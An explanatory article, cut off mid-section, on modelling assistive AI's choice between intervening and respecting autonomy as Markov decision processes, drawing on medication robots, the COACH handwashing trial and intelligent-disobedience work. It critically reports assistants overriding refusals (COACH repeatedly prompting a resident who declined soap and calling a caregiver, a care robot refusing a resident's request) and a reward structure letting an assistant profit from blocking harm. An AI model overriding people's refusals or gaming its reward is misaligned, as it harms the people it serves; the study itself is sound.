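# Modelling the choice between intervening and respecting autonomy in assistive AI as a sequential decision problem

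## Refused help as a decision problem

Assistive AI is software, sometimes with a robot's body, that helps people with daily tasks such as taking medicine or getting out of bed. It sometimes has to choose between acting for a person's good and letting that person decide. Researchers can model this choice as a sequential decision problem, a mathematical description of a situation in which an agent acts, the situation changes, and the agent acts again. The designer of the model has to specify what the assistant can do, what it can observe and what counts as a good result. The designer also has to represent the person's autonomy (roughly, governing one's life by one's own choices) in a form that a computer can handle, which is most of the difficulty.

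One example has run through this research since 2006: a missed dose. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot that tells an older person at home when a medicine is due. The person can snooze the reminder or acknowledge it. In the troublesome case she snoozes once, then acknowledges, and the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It has three options:

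- **Record** the missed dose in a log and reset the timer for the next one.
- **Remind** her again.
- **Report** the missed dose at once to a care worker elsewhere.

Recording a refusal has much the same effect as reporting it, because the care worker reads the log several times a week. Recording delays the news, and nobody interferes in the meantime, but it does not keep the refusal private. Reminding the person again encourages her to take the medicine while leaving her free to ignore the reminder. If she never gives in, however, the outcome is the same as if the assistant had recorded the refusal at the start, except that she has also had to put up with repeated reminders. Ramanayake and Nallur write that the option "degenerates" into recording.

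Oddly, this set-up gives the person no button for "no". She can only snooze or acknowledge, so the robot has to infer a refusal when she acknowledges but doesn't take the tablet. When Ramanayake and Nallur count recording as good for autonomy, they assume she meant to miss the dose, but she may have forgotten.

Systems other than reminder robots also face this choice. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, sorts care robots into two overlapping groups: physically assistive robots, which lift and carry, and socially assistive robots, which talk, keep company or connect people with each other. Software without a body can face the same problem. A language-model assistant, a program that answers text with text, may warn someone against stopping a prescribed drug. If the person replies that they have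 decided to stop anyway, the assistant has to choose whether to help, argue or decline.

### From medical ethics to machine ethics

The problem of refused help began with human doctors. In the 1980s, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock studied who should decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) considers older people who lack competence, the ability to make a given decision for oneself. Their 1989 book of the same name sets out a general theory with a detailed analysis of competence.

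Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines behave acceptably towards people. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), a paper in this field, draws on that book for a dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment recommended by a health-care professional, who must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The right choice depends partly on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, for which the paper sets three conditions. The patient must understand the medical situation and the likely result of going without treatment. The decision must be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change.

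In two of their examples, these conditions matter more than how much the patient stands to lose. Because of long-standing religious beliefs, one patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. The professional should accept his refusal, even though he has far more to lose than the second patient. The second patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Here the professional should try again.

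Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson later programmed a humanoid robot, Nao, to handle this dilemma. As they described in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), Nao brings a patient medicine, issues reminders and emails an overseer, typically a physician, when necessary. The overseer enters the greatest harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur, as well as the greatest benefit at stake and how long it would take to be lost. The robot recalculates as the hours pass, using a principle that a program learned from ethicists' judgements of cases like the two above.

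The move from doctor to robot changed the problem. A doctor who tries again can ask why the patient refused, and the answer may settle what to do. The robot's designers assumed the patient was a competent adult and did not account for why the patient refused. The robot could also call in an overseer. Timing became morally relevant because, on the Andersons' account, the robot could violate autonomy by reminding the patient too often or notifying the overseer too soon.

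### Why the choice is sequential

Missed doses and reminders both have cumulative effects, so a fifth reminder in an hour is not equivalent to the first. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation gives some idea of how much this history matters. They consulted an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience, varying the medicine and the number of doses already missed. The simulation runs in time steps, with several steps to each exchange. For a medicine of medium importance, such as a blood-pressure tablet, the practitioner advised reporting at step 19 if the person had missed no earlier doses and at step 10 if she had missed two. For insulin, the advice was to report at step 10 in both cases. For a painkiller, it was to record rather than report, at step 19 or step 18.

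The history made a large difference for one of the three medicines, the one of intermediate importance. This is weak evidence, from one practitioner and a simulated resident who never gives in, but the pattern makes sense. The history hardly matters when a single missed dose can kill, or when no number of missed doses does much harm.

The Andersons' robot and Ramanayake and Nallur's robot both respond to past events, but neither plans ahead. Each scores its options afresh at every moment, without calculating how a reminder now will affect the choices available an hour later. A sequential decision model adds that calculation.

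### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, define it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$, whose four parts fit the medication case as follows:

- $S$ is a set of **states**, the situations that can arise. One state might be "blood-pressure tablet due, one reminder refused, no doses missed this week".
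- $A$ is a set of **actions**: record, remind, report.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the **transition function**, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If a second reminder works one time in three, then $T$ gives ⅓ for the move from "refused once" to "taken" under the action "remind".
- $R(s,a)$ is the **reward**, a number for doing $a$ in $s$. It might count an untreated day as a loss to health and a report as a loss to autonomy.

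The model is named after the Markov property, under which the next state depends only on the present state and action. If three refusals last week should matter today, the designer has to include the number of refusals in today's state.

A **policy**, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its **value** in a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total reward that the assistant can expect from there on if it follows the policy. Rewards further off usually count for less, and the **discount factor** $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward $n$ steps away shrinks by $\gamma^n$. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

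$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted, probability-weighted average value of the states that action may lead to. In every state, the best policy picks the action that maximizes this sum.

Suppose the person has refused once, and let $p$ be the probability that she takes the tablet after another reminder. The three brackets are then:

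$$\text{remind:}\quad R(s,\text{remind}) + \gamma\,[\,p\,V^*(\text{taken}) + (1-p)\,V^*(\text{refused twice})\,]$$

$$\text{record:}\quad R(s,\text{record}) + \gamma\,V^*(\text{one dose missed})$$

$$\text{report:}\quad R(s,\text{report}) + \gamma\,V^*(\text{care worker informed})$$

The term $V^*(\text{refused twice})$ is the value of the best of the same three options one step later. A reminder therefore keeps the other two options open, whereas nobody can take back a report. With $\gamma = 0$ this term vanishes and the assistant compares only immediate rewards. For the report line, the designer has to specify what happens afterwards, including what the care worker does and, quite possibly, the person's loss of trust in the assistant. If the designer leaves these out, a report appears to have no further consequences.

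The equation also shows when to stop reminding. Trying one more reminder, and recording the refusal if it fails, adds $pG - c$ to the value of recording straight away, where $G$ is how much better "taken" is than "missed" and $c$ measures the annoyance and pressure the reminder causes. This ignores discounting over so short a time. Another reminder is worth giving only while $pG > c$. If each refusal lowers $p$ and raises $c$, as seems likely, the best policy is to remind a few times and then stop. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation the resident never takes the medicine, so $p$ is zero and each further reminder only adds annoyance and pressure. This explains their remark about reminding that degenerates. One of their simulated robots kept asking anyway, and one of the two ethicists who rated its behaviour found it unacceptable.

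The discount factor $\gamma$ is partly a technical setting, but whoever sets it also favours either intervening or leaving the person alone, perhaps without noticing. Nashed and colleagues note that a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps values finite when the process never ends, as with a tablet taken for life, and that $\gamma$ is often 1 when there is a fixed deadline, as with a week of antibiotics. A reminder annoys the person now, while the stroke it may prevent would come years later, so a low $\gamma$ favours leaving her alone and a high one favours pressing her.

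### Planning and learning by trial

If the designer knows both the transition function and the reward, the assistant can find its policy by planning. It computes the value of every state and uses these values to choose the best actions before it interacts with anyone. If either is unknown, the assistant can use reinforcement learning, trying actions, observing the rewards and gradually estimating which actions are best. As it learns, it mixes actions that look best so far with exploratory ones.

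Exploration is awkward in someone's home because it means reporting a person to a care worker partly to see what happens. Two doses a day give 730 occasions a year, which is very few for learning by trial, and each one affects a real person. A designer can train the assistant on simulated people instead, but the simulation then contains the designer's guesses about how people refuse. Learning by trial does not supply the reward either. A sensor can register that a tablet has left its box, but nothing in the home measures a loss of autonomy, so a person has to specify that part of the reward.

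### When the reason for refusing is hidden

In an MDP, the assistant can always observe the current state. The reminder robot can detect that the tablet is still in the box, but not whether the person forgot, decided against the medicine or misunderstood what it is for. For such cases, Nashed and colleagues mention the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a variant in which the assistant cannot observe the state directly and maintains a belief about it.

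A POMDP adds two things to an MDP: a set of possible observations, and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The belief $b$ assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation the assistant revises it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states that fit what the assistant observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The Bellman equation still applies, with beliefs in place of states.

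Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 50% probability to the person having forgotten the tablet and 50% to their having decided against it. A person who forgot will acknowledge a reminder and still leave the tablet one time in five, while a person who has decided against it will do so nine times in ten. One more ignored reminder raises the probability of a deliberate refusal to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. A reminder can therefore be worth issuing for what the response reveals, even when it is unlikely to work, though asking the person directly, as a doctor would, is simpler.

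A person who refuses help deliberately may still be confused, and the confusion is harder to observe. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, discuss a person who tells a lifting robot to let go of them over the side of a high balcony. They argue that even if the person were competent to make this request, designers would have good reason to program the robot not to comply, because it could not normally tell whether the person was competent. They generally put autonomy above safety, but they see a problem here because the person's competence is a hidden state.

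### What the assistant is supposed to respect

The reward or the belief is meant to represent autonomy, but autonomy has more than one meaning, and the medication case has a different answer under each.

In one sense, autonomy means **non-interference**, with others leaving the person's decisions alone. Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), describes a right of adults of normal competence to decide the character of their own lives, which leaves them free to make poor investments and to smoke in private. English law treats medical decisions similarly. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* recounts the case of Ms B, who refused treatment that was keeping her alive. Her carers believed that she would eventually value her life again, but the court held that she had capacity and that her view should prevail. A patient with capacity may refuse treatment for rational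 reasons, irrational reasons or no reason. An assistant built on this idea would check for capacity and, if the person has it, leave the tablet alone.

In another sense autonomy is **competent self-government**, and a choice is protected if it is well enough informed and reasoned. The Andersons' three conditions belong here. Which choices are protected then depends on the test of competence. *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life* reports that Buchanan and Brock distinguished a minimal standard, an outcome standard and a process standard. Roughly, the first is based on whether the patient can express a preference at all, the second on what the patient chooses, and the third on how the patient reasons. The outcome standard is unsuitable for an assistant, because if refusing a useful medicine counts as evidence of incompetence, no refusal that matters will pass the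 test.

A milder form of the same worry applies to the view in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* that riskier decisions require clearer evidence of competence. On that view, a person might be competent enough to refuse the painkiller but not the insulin. A designer who adopts this view and also includes health separately in the reward counts the risk twice, once as harm and once as a reason to discount the refusal. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, go further and deny that competence determines when others may overrule a refusal.

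In a third sense autonomy is **relational**, meaning that people form and carry out their choices with the support of others, and bad relationships can damage their ability to choose at all. Sorell and Draper separate autonomy from independence with the example of a man who makes his own choice to be a sailor but needs a shipping company to employ him. The relational sense fits old age well, because a frail person can likewise decide for herself but need help to act on her decision. On this view, an assistant that explains what the tablet is for may strengthen her autonomy, and so may a phone call from a care worker she trusts, although the same call would be an intrusion if autonomy meant non-interference.

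Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers call it **soft** when the choice is not the person's own, because she is misinformed, confused or under pressure, or when the interference lasts only long enough to find out whether it is. They call it **hard** when it overrides an informed and competent choice. Trying again with the man who denies his cancer is soft paternalism, while forcing the antibiotic on the religious believer would be hard. The reminder robot has a single "report" action that can lead to either kind. Reporting is soft paternalism if it leads someone to ask whether the person has become confused, but hard if it leads someone to stand over her until she swallows the tablet when she knew what she was doing in refusing it.

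**Promoting** autonomy also differs from **respecting** it. Promoting it means bringing about as much of it as possible, over a whole life if need be, while respecting it means letting a person's present choice stand, even if overriding that choice would leave them with more choices later. The two conflict when a skipped tablet may lead to a stroke, and with it years of being unable to decide much at all. Sorell and Draper use both words without distinguishing them. Their proposal that a medication sensor should alert the person and not a remote carer respects autonomy, and it removes "report" from the assistant's list of actions. When they add, about the balcony, that loss of life undermines the exercise of autonomy, they are reasoning about promotion. An MDP that gives a reward for autonomy at each step and sums the rewards also tends to promote autonomy, since its optimal policy can be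 to override a refusal today so that the person can make more choices next year.

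## Choosing the states and actions

An assistant cannot respond to a person's reasons if the designer leaves them out of the state, or ask a question if the list of actions contains none. COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting Activities in the Home) shows how much these choices matter. Engineers and occupational therapists in Toronto built several versions of it in the 2000s to talk people with dementia through washing their hands. They chose handwashing because it is fairly safe but takes planning and initiative, which dementia erodes. A camera above the sink follows the person's hands, and a voice prompts the person when they seem stuck.

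### The 2005 model

The first version relied on hand-coded rules. In 2005 Boger, Poupart and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, replaced the rules with an MDP and a POMDP. Their state variables fall into four groups:

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| The sink | Where the hands are (tap, soap, towel, sink, water or away); whether the water is on |
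| Progress | Latest step done; furthest step reached; whether this step is a repeat; whether the person is getting anywhere with it |
| History | Prompts given for this step (0 to 3 or more); time waited since the last prompt (0 to 4 or more); type and detail of the last prompt; times the person has slipped back (0 to 3 or more) |
| The person (POMDP only) | Responsiveness to prompts, low or high |

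The assistant has 20 actions. Eighteen are prompts for six tasks, such as turning on the water or using the soap, with three levels of detail for each task. A general prompt tells the person to use the soap, while a specific one might mention the pink bottle on the left. The other two actions are waiting and calling a caregiver.

Finishing the task earns 300 points, and each step earns 3 the first time the person completes it. Each prompt subtracts 4, 5 or 7 points, depending on how detailed it is. Boger and colleagues set these numbers using brief conversations with caregivers, earlier trials and much trial and error.

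Even the smallest penalty for a prompt is larger than the reward for a step, so nearly all the prompting is due to the 300 points for finishing. By the earlier rule for reminders, and ignoring the small step rewards, a prompt is worth giving if it raises the probability of finishing by more than its penalty divided by 300. That threshold is 1.3 percentage points for a general prompt and 2.3 for a specific one. With these rewards, the assistant will annoy the person quite a lot to make them slightly more likely to finish washing their hands.

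The designers set the penalty for calling a caregiver at 1,000 points to keep their evaluation blind, not to reflect anyone's well-being. They wanted professional caregivers to rate videos of the prompting without knowing that a computer had chosen some of the prompts, and a call for help would have revealed this. They assumed that a call always gets the hands washed, which earns about 300 points, so calling would score about 300 − 1,000 = −700. Waiting forever carried no penalty, so the assistant never called.

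A realistic cost would matter a great deal. Let $C$ be the cost of a call, $q$ the probability that the person finishes without one, and $k$ the expected cost of the prompts this would take. Calling now beats never calling when

$$300 - C > 300q - k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < 1 - \frac{C-k}{300}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and $C$ is 100, the assistant should call once the person's chance of finishing alone drops below 70%. If $C$ is 250, it should wait until that chance drops below 20%. A designer who sets a higher $C$ therefore leaves a struggling person alone with the assistant for longer.

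In the videos, an actor played the person with dementia, and a caregiver either chose her own prompts or read out the computer's. Thirty professional caregivers rated the human's prompting higher on all five criteria, though none suspected that a computer was involved. They also marked the system down for not answering the actor's questions, such as where the soap was, although it had no way of hearing them.

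### Adding the person's attitude

*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the next version, a POMDP with 207,360 states and 25 actions. The assistant now estimates three hidden traits, together called the person's attitude. The first is the level of dementia, which the model treats as fixed for weeks. The second is awareness, or whether the person knows what they are doing, which can change within a session. The third is responsiveness, the kind of prompt the person will respond to, if any.

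The rewards depend on these traits. A prompt carries a larger penalty if the person is aware, and a detailed prompt carries a larger penalty than a brief one because it may make the person feel less independent. Calling a caregiver carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive. This is a rough form of soft paternalism, since the penalty for interfering is smaller when the person does not seem to know what they are doing.

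In simulations, this policy averaged 4.8 points and a set of hand-made thresholds averaged 4.6, which was not a significant difference. Always calling the caregiver scored −105. For a simulated person who was only mildly impaired and fully aware, doing nothing scored 9.7 and the POMDP policy scored 8.3, so helping slightly lowered the score as the designers had defined it.

### The trial

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of this version with six residents of a care home in Toronto, whose substitute decision makers gave consent. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, in four phases of ten sessions that alternated between prompting by a caregiver and prompting by COACH. In the caregiver phases, she prompted as she normally would. In the COACH phases, she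 left the room and returned only if the system called her or she was worried about the resident.

The headline results cover the five residents with moderate dementia. With COACH they completed 11% more steps without a caregiver's help and needed 60% fewer interactions with her. (The body of the paper gives 66%, but the individual averages work out at about 60%.) The averages per session vary a lot from person to person:

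| Resident | Steps without caregiver's help, out of 5: COACH off → on | Caregiver interactions: COACH off → on |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (severe dementia) | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0.00 |
| S4 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0.00 |
| S5 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |

S3 and S6 needed little help to begin with. S4 and S5 account for more than 90% of the fall in interactions among the five. Including S1 shrinks the average fall from 60% to about 20%. Scores on a standard test of cognitive impairment poorly predicted who would do well. S5 had the best score of the six, yet completed fewer steps than anyone else with moderate dementia.

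Mihailidis and colleagues also report that 78% of COACH's actions were clinically correct (77% in the body of the paper). In most of these cases, the person needed no prompt and COACH gave none. COACH gave 299 prompts, 152 of them when the person had made no error. Most of the mistaken prompts were to use the soap, often after the person had already finished washing, and participant S6 sometimes told the system to shut up.

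### What counted as independence

The trial counted a step as independent if the person did it without human help, even if they did it because COACH had told them to. Such steps also received the top score on a separate scale of functional ability. The POMDP's reward penalised prompts, but the trial's measures of independence did not account for dependence on COACH.

Counting this way has some merit. Hoey and colleagues point out that depending on a caregiver can make people feel angry and helpless, particularly in the washroom, and a recorded voice may be easier to tolerate. But this is an argument for protecting privacy, which a designer could measure directly.

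Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that people could start using COACH early in dementia without any negative effects, since S3 and S6 did as well with it as without it. The measure matters more here, because someone who had learned to wait for the voice before each step would still score five out of five. The third phase, when COACH was switched off again, is better evidence. S4 and S5 both did more steps alone in that phase than in the first, so they showed no sign of having lost skills, at least after two weeks.

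It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompts. The caregiver had left the room, which by itself would reduce interactions. COACH waited longer than most caregivers would, and some residents resumed the task on their own after a pause. A caregiver told to wait might have achieved part of the same gain, but the trial did not test this.

### When a refusal looks like a lapse

S8 could wash her hands well but consistently left out the soap. COACH prompted her to use it in almost every session. She would often reply, "No thank you, I don't want to," but the system had no speech recognition.

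In one session described by Hoey and colleagues, the assistant prompted S8 to use the soap after 31 seconds, then showed her a video. When she still did not respond, it estimated that she was most likely unaware and unresponsive, and it called the caregiver after about 70 seconds. The caregiver pointed to the soap and S8 used it. She may have been glad of the help, or she may have given in because a person was now standing there. The functional scale doesn't separate these possibilities either, because it scores both making no attempt and refusing as zero.

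A caregiver might be right to insist, because S8 had moderate dementia and a care home has other residents to protect from infection. But insisting involves a judgement about her competence and her reasons, and COACH's designers made that judgement in advance for every user when they left reasons out of the state.

Grześ, Hoey and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems*, make explicit the assumption that a person fails to do the expected step only because they lack an ability it requires. Under this assumption, a person who does nothing either lacks an ability or is in a situation that calls for no action. Their method allows people with no training in POMDPs to build similar assistants for other tasks. The designer fills in a table of steps and the abilities each one requires, such as recognizing the cup when making tea, and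 the software creates one prompt for each ability. If someone stops because they no longer want tea, they appear to have a cognitive problem, and the assistant may shine a light on the cup to help them recognize it.

Leaving out reasons also makes the assistant's predictions worse. Let $x$ be everything in the assistant's state and $m$ the person's reason for not acting. The policy has to choose the same action for every $m$, and its transition probabilities are averages over the reasons:

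$$\bar T(x,a,x') = \sum_m \Pr(m \mid x)\; T\big((x,m),a,x'\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt works 60% of the time on people who forgot the soap and 5% of the time on people who don't want it, and that the two groups are equally common. The first prompt then works 32.5% of the time. The people who ignore it are mostly those who don't want soap, so a second prompt works only 21% of the time, and a third 13%. The sink looks the same each time, but the chance of success depends on how many prompts have already failed, so the process no longer has the Markov property.

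### Putting the past into the state

Adding history to the state fixes this, just as a count of past refusals does in the example of the missed tablet. If the state includes the number of ignored prompts, the probabilities of 32.5%, 21% and 13% belong to three different states. In principle, a designer can make any process Markov by using its whole history as the state.

Recording the full history makes the state space very large. Twenty reminders, each heeded or ignored, have over a million possible histories, while a count of the ignored ones has only 21 possible values. Even small counters multiply the number of states. The 2005 model had 25,090,560 states without the responsiveness variable, and its three counters (prompts, waiting time and slips) account for a factor of 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. Adding responsiveness doubled the total, and finding an approximate policy for the resulting POMDP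 took nearly 43 hours. Hoey and colleagues made their later model far smaller, partly by keeping little history beyond the last prompt. They also left out explicit timing variables, which would have made the state space too large, and used a separate rule to decide when the assistant should update its beliefs.

When designers compress history, they decide which past events can affect later decisions. A counter that stops at three cannot distinguish a fourth refusal from a fortieth. COACH's designers chose their counters to predict whether the next prompt would work, not to make the system respect earlier refusals. When someone ignored COACH's prompts, it typically played a video and then called the caregiver. The only estimate they designed to carry over from day to day was the person's level of dementia. If S8 refused soap on Monday, that would not give COACH a reason to leave her alone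 on Tuesday, though her lack of response could raise its estimate of how severe her dementia was.

The state also has to include any promises the assistant has made. Suppose the assistant tells someone that it will not mention their tablet again before supper. At four o'clock the tablet and the person may be exactly as they would have been without the promise, but a reminder would now break it. The designer has to add a variable for the promise and when it expires, and make the reward or the available actions depend on that variable. Without that dependence, recording the promise would not stop the assistant from giving the reminder.

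*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts without an explicit request, includes a "permission ledger" that lists what the person has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, withdrawal or change of scope can alter the ledger, so the assistant cannot infer permission just because the person went along with something last time. In its model, the ledger sets a hard limit on what the assistant may do.

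### Obeying, disobeying and asking

The list of actions can itself create a dilemma. Guide dogs learn to disobey a command that would take their handler into traffic, and roboticists call this kind of override **intelligent disobedience**. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models it as a game in which the person proposes an action and the assistant can only obey or disobey. The person knows which actions lead to the goal, but only the assistant can tell which of the others are harmful. The assistant gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless action or allowing a harmful one.

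If the person can reach the goal safely, the two players' best strategies lead the person there. But the game can also contain sets of states from which no harmless action leads towards the goal, which Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps. In a safety trap, the assistant can keep earning a point for each harmful proposal it blocks while the person makes no progress. An assistant rewarded for preventing harm therefore benefits when the person keeps attempting harmful things.

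Two actions suit a dog, which cannot explain that a car is coming, but an assistant that can talk has better options. Adding a single action, "warn", would make disobedience unnecessary, because the person in this game loses a point if harmed and so would have every reason to avoid actions they knew were harmful. Hornig and Mirsky mention that others could extend the game with further interventions.

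Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, consider a robot that can talk. Mohammed, a care home resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum instead, but he insists on the bag. The robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, which conflicts with its standing objective of protecting his health. It then tries what the researchers call mediation, explaining why it won't fetch the bag and suggesting gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

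The conclusion about the cigarette depends heavily on the robot's model, in which the three ways to relax are gum, meditation and smoking. Once Mohammed turns down the gum and insists on the bag, smoking is the obvious candidate. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone he wants for entertainment, and that he may not share the robot's goal of protecting his health. The robot could also ask him what he wants from the bag.

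Tang and colleagues give a formula for what a question is worth. Let $V(b)$ be the value of acting on the present belief $b$, $b^y$ the belief after answer $y$, and $C_Q$ the burden of being asked. If nothing else about the question matters, it is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[V(b^y)\big] - V(b) - C_Q$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Mohammed wants cigarettes and a 40% chance that he wants his phone. Fetching the bag is worth +1 if he wants the phone and −2 if he wants cigarettes, and refusing is worth 0. With these invented numbers, fetching without asking is worth −0.8, so a robot that can only obey or disobey will refuse. If Mohammed answers honestly and the burden of the question is 0.1, asking is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3, because the robot can then fetch the bag if he wants his phone and refuse if he wants cigarettes.

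Asking resolves dilemmas that come from missing information, but if Mohammed replies that he wants a cigarette and knows what it will do to his lungs, he and the robot still disagree. The robot can explain and offer gum again, but this soon resembles the repeated reminders to take a tablet. It could also fetch the bag and leave the staff to enforce the smoking ban, an option Paster and colleagues do not consider.

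### When to act, and who sets the options

Tang and colleagues give the assistant four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting (with a suggestion or a draft, for instance) and acting. Silence keeps open the possibility of stepping in later, so its value includes the value of that possibility. Where $Q(b,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, the assistant should speak or act only if

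$$\max_{a \neq \text{silent}} Q(b,a) - Q(b,\text{silent}) > 0$$

The assistant must therefore predict both whether someone needs help and whether to offer it now or wait. The person at the sink may need help but still do better with ten more seconds to think. Learning when to stay silent is hard because the assistant can observe how people react to its suggestions, but when it says nothing, it often cannot tell whether they wanted help.

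Someone also has to judge whether the timing was right. Caregivers and researchers did this in the COACH studies. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) criticizes tests that allow only one correct moment to intervene, and instead judges an AI's timing in group chats by the participants' preferences. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) found that students most often wanted an AI tutor to start with small hints and add more only as needed, which is similar to how COACH escalates. It recommends escalating only when the learner's agency seems insufficient. This is sensible, but a refusal can also look like insufficient agency, as it did with S8.

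*When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the scene, which sensors can record, from the context, which is what the situation means to the person. COACH's camera can record hands moving away from the soap, but not why they moved. Jung, Yoon and colleagues recommend letting people defer, reject or modify what the assistant proposes. The recommendation is untested, but it would help with both states and actions. A "no" button, which the medication robot lacked, would give the person another option and let the assistant observe a refusal directly.

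Planning cannot reveal a missing option, because the Bellman equation takes the maximum only over the listed actions. The same problem affects the options an assistant presents to a person. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that much of AI ethics starts too late, because it assumes the options are settled and asks how well the AI helps someone choose between them. By ranking paths and describing some as realistic or responsible, an AI also influences which futures a person considers. People may then feel they have chosen freely even though the system had already narrowed their options.

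Ji's argument is conceptual, and its examples concern careers and other life-changing decisions. It has little bearing on a task like using soap, and applies more naturally to an older person deciding whether to leave home, if the assistant compares three care homes but never mentions adapting the house. Family members and doctors narrow people's options too, and Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable. The particular worry about AI is that it can turn a vague and changeable hope into a definite plan before the person has had time to test it. Ji asks designers to keep alternatives visible until the person makes an irreversible commitment. For Mohammed's robot, a modest start would be to add "something else" both to the ways of relaxing it offers him and to its guesses about what is in the bag.

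## Choosing a measure of autonomy

Even if the assistant can recognize a refusal, its designer must still decide how much is lost by overriding it. An MDP needs that loss as a number, so researchers have looked for a measurable proxy for autonomy. One proposal measures how well the help fits the person's need. Most recent work instead measures how much the person can make happen, which has an awkward consequence for refusals.

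### The fit between help and need

Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, start from occupational therapy, where therapists try to give just enough help to keep a task moving. One manual for therapists lists nine levels of assistance, from verbal support (1) to doing everything for the person (9). In their example, a robot watches someone sort pills into a grid. When the person first misplaces a pill, the robot might estimate their need at 2 and remark that there is a mistake. If the person hesitates and looks at the robot, it might raise its estimate to 3 and suggest moving the blue pill. The person's autonomy is then

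$$\text{autonomy} = \frac{c - |\text{need} - \text{assistance}|}{c}$$

where $c$ is the largest possible gap between need and assistance. The score is 1 when the two match exactly.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 (no help) to 9, so $c = 9$. For a person whose need is 5, help at level 2 and help at level 8 both score 6/9, or 0.67. The measure therefore penalises too little help as heavily as too much, although only too much help interferes with what the person is doing. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen count too little help as a loss because someone who knows there is a mistake but can't find it may lose confidence and give up. This is plausible, especially if autonomy is relational, but it doesn't show that the two losses are equal. A designer could easily give them different penalties.

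Consent is harder to add. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen write that a robot should respect the person's choices, but the formula has no term for those choices. Suppose a man's need is 9 and he refuses all help with his pills. His autonomy score is 1 if the robot sorts them anyway and 0 if it leaves him alone. The robot also estimates need partly from lack of progress, so if he stops sorting, he will seem to need more help the longer he refuses it. COACH had the same problem with the woman who didn't want soap.

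The paper's rule for choosing an action also contains a slip. It minimises need minus assistance without taking the absolute value, so the robot would always give the most help available. The surrounding text makes it clear that the rule is meant to choose the action whose level of assistance is closest to the person's need. With that correction, the formula is a reasonable measure of how well judged the help is, provided the person has already agreed to be helped.

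### Counting what a person can bring about

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, borrowing an idea from the theory of communication. The **capacity** of a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, is the largest amount of information it can carry. Here the channel is the world: the person puts in an action, and a later state comes out. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, measured in bits:

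$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

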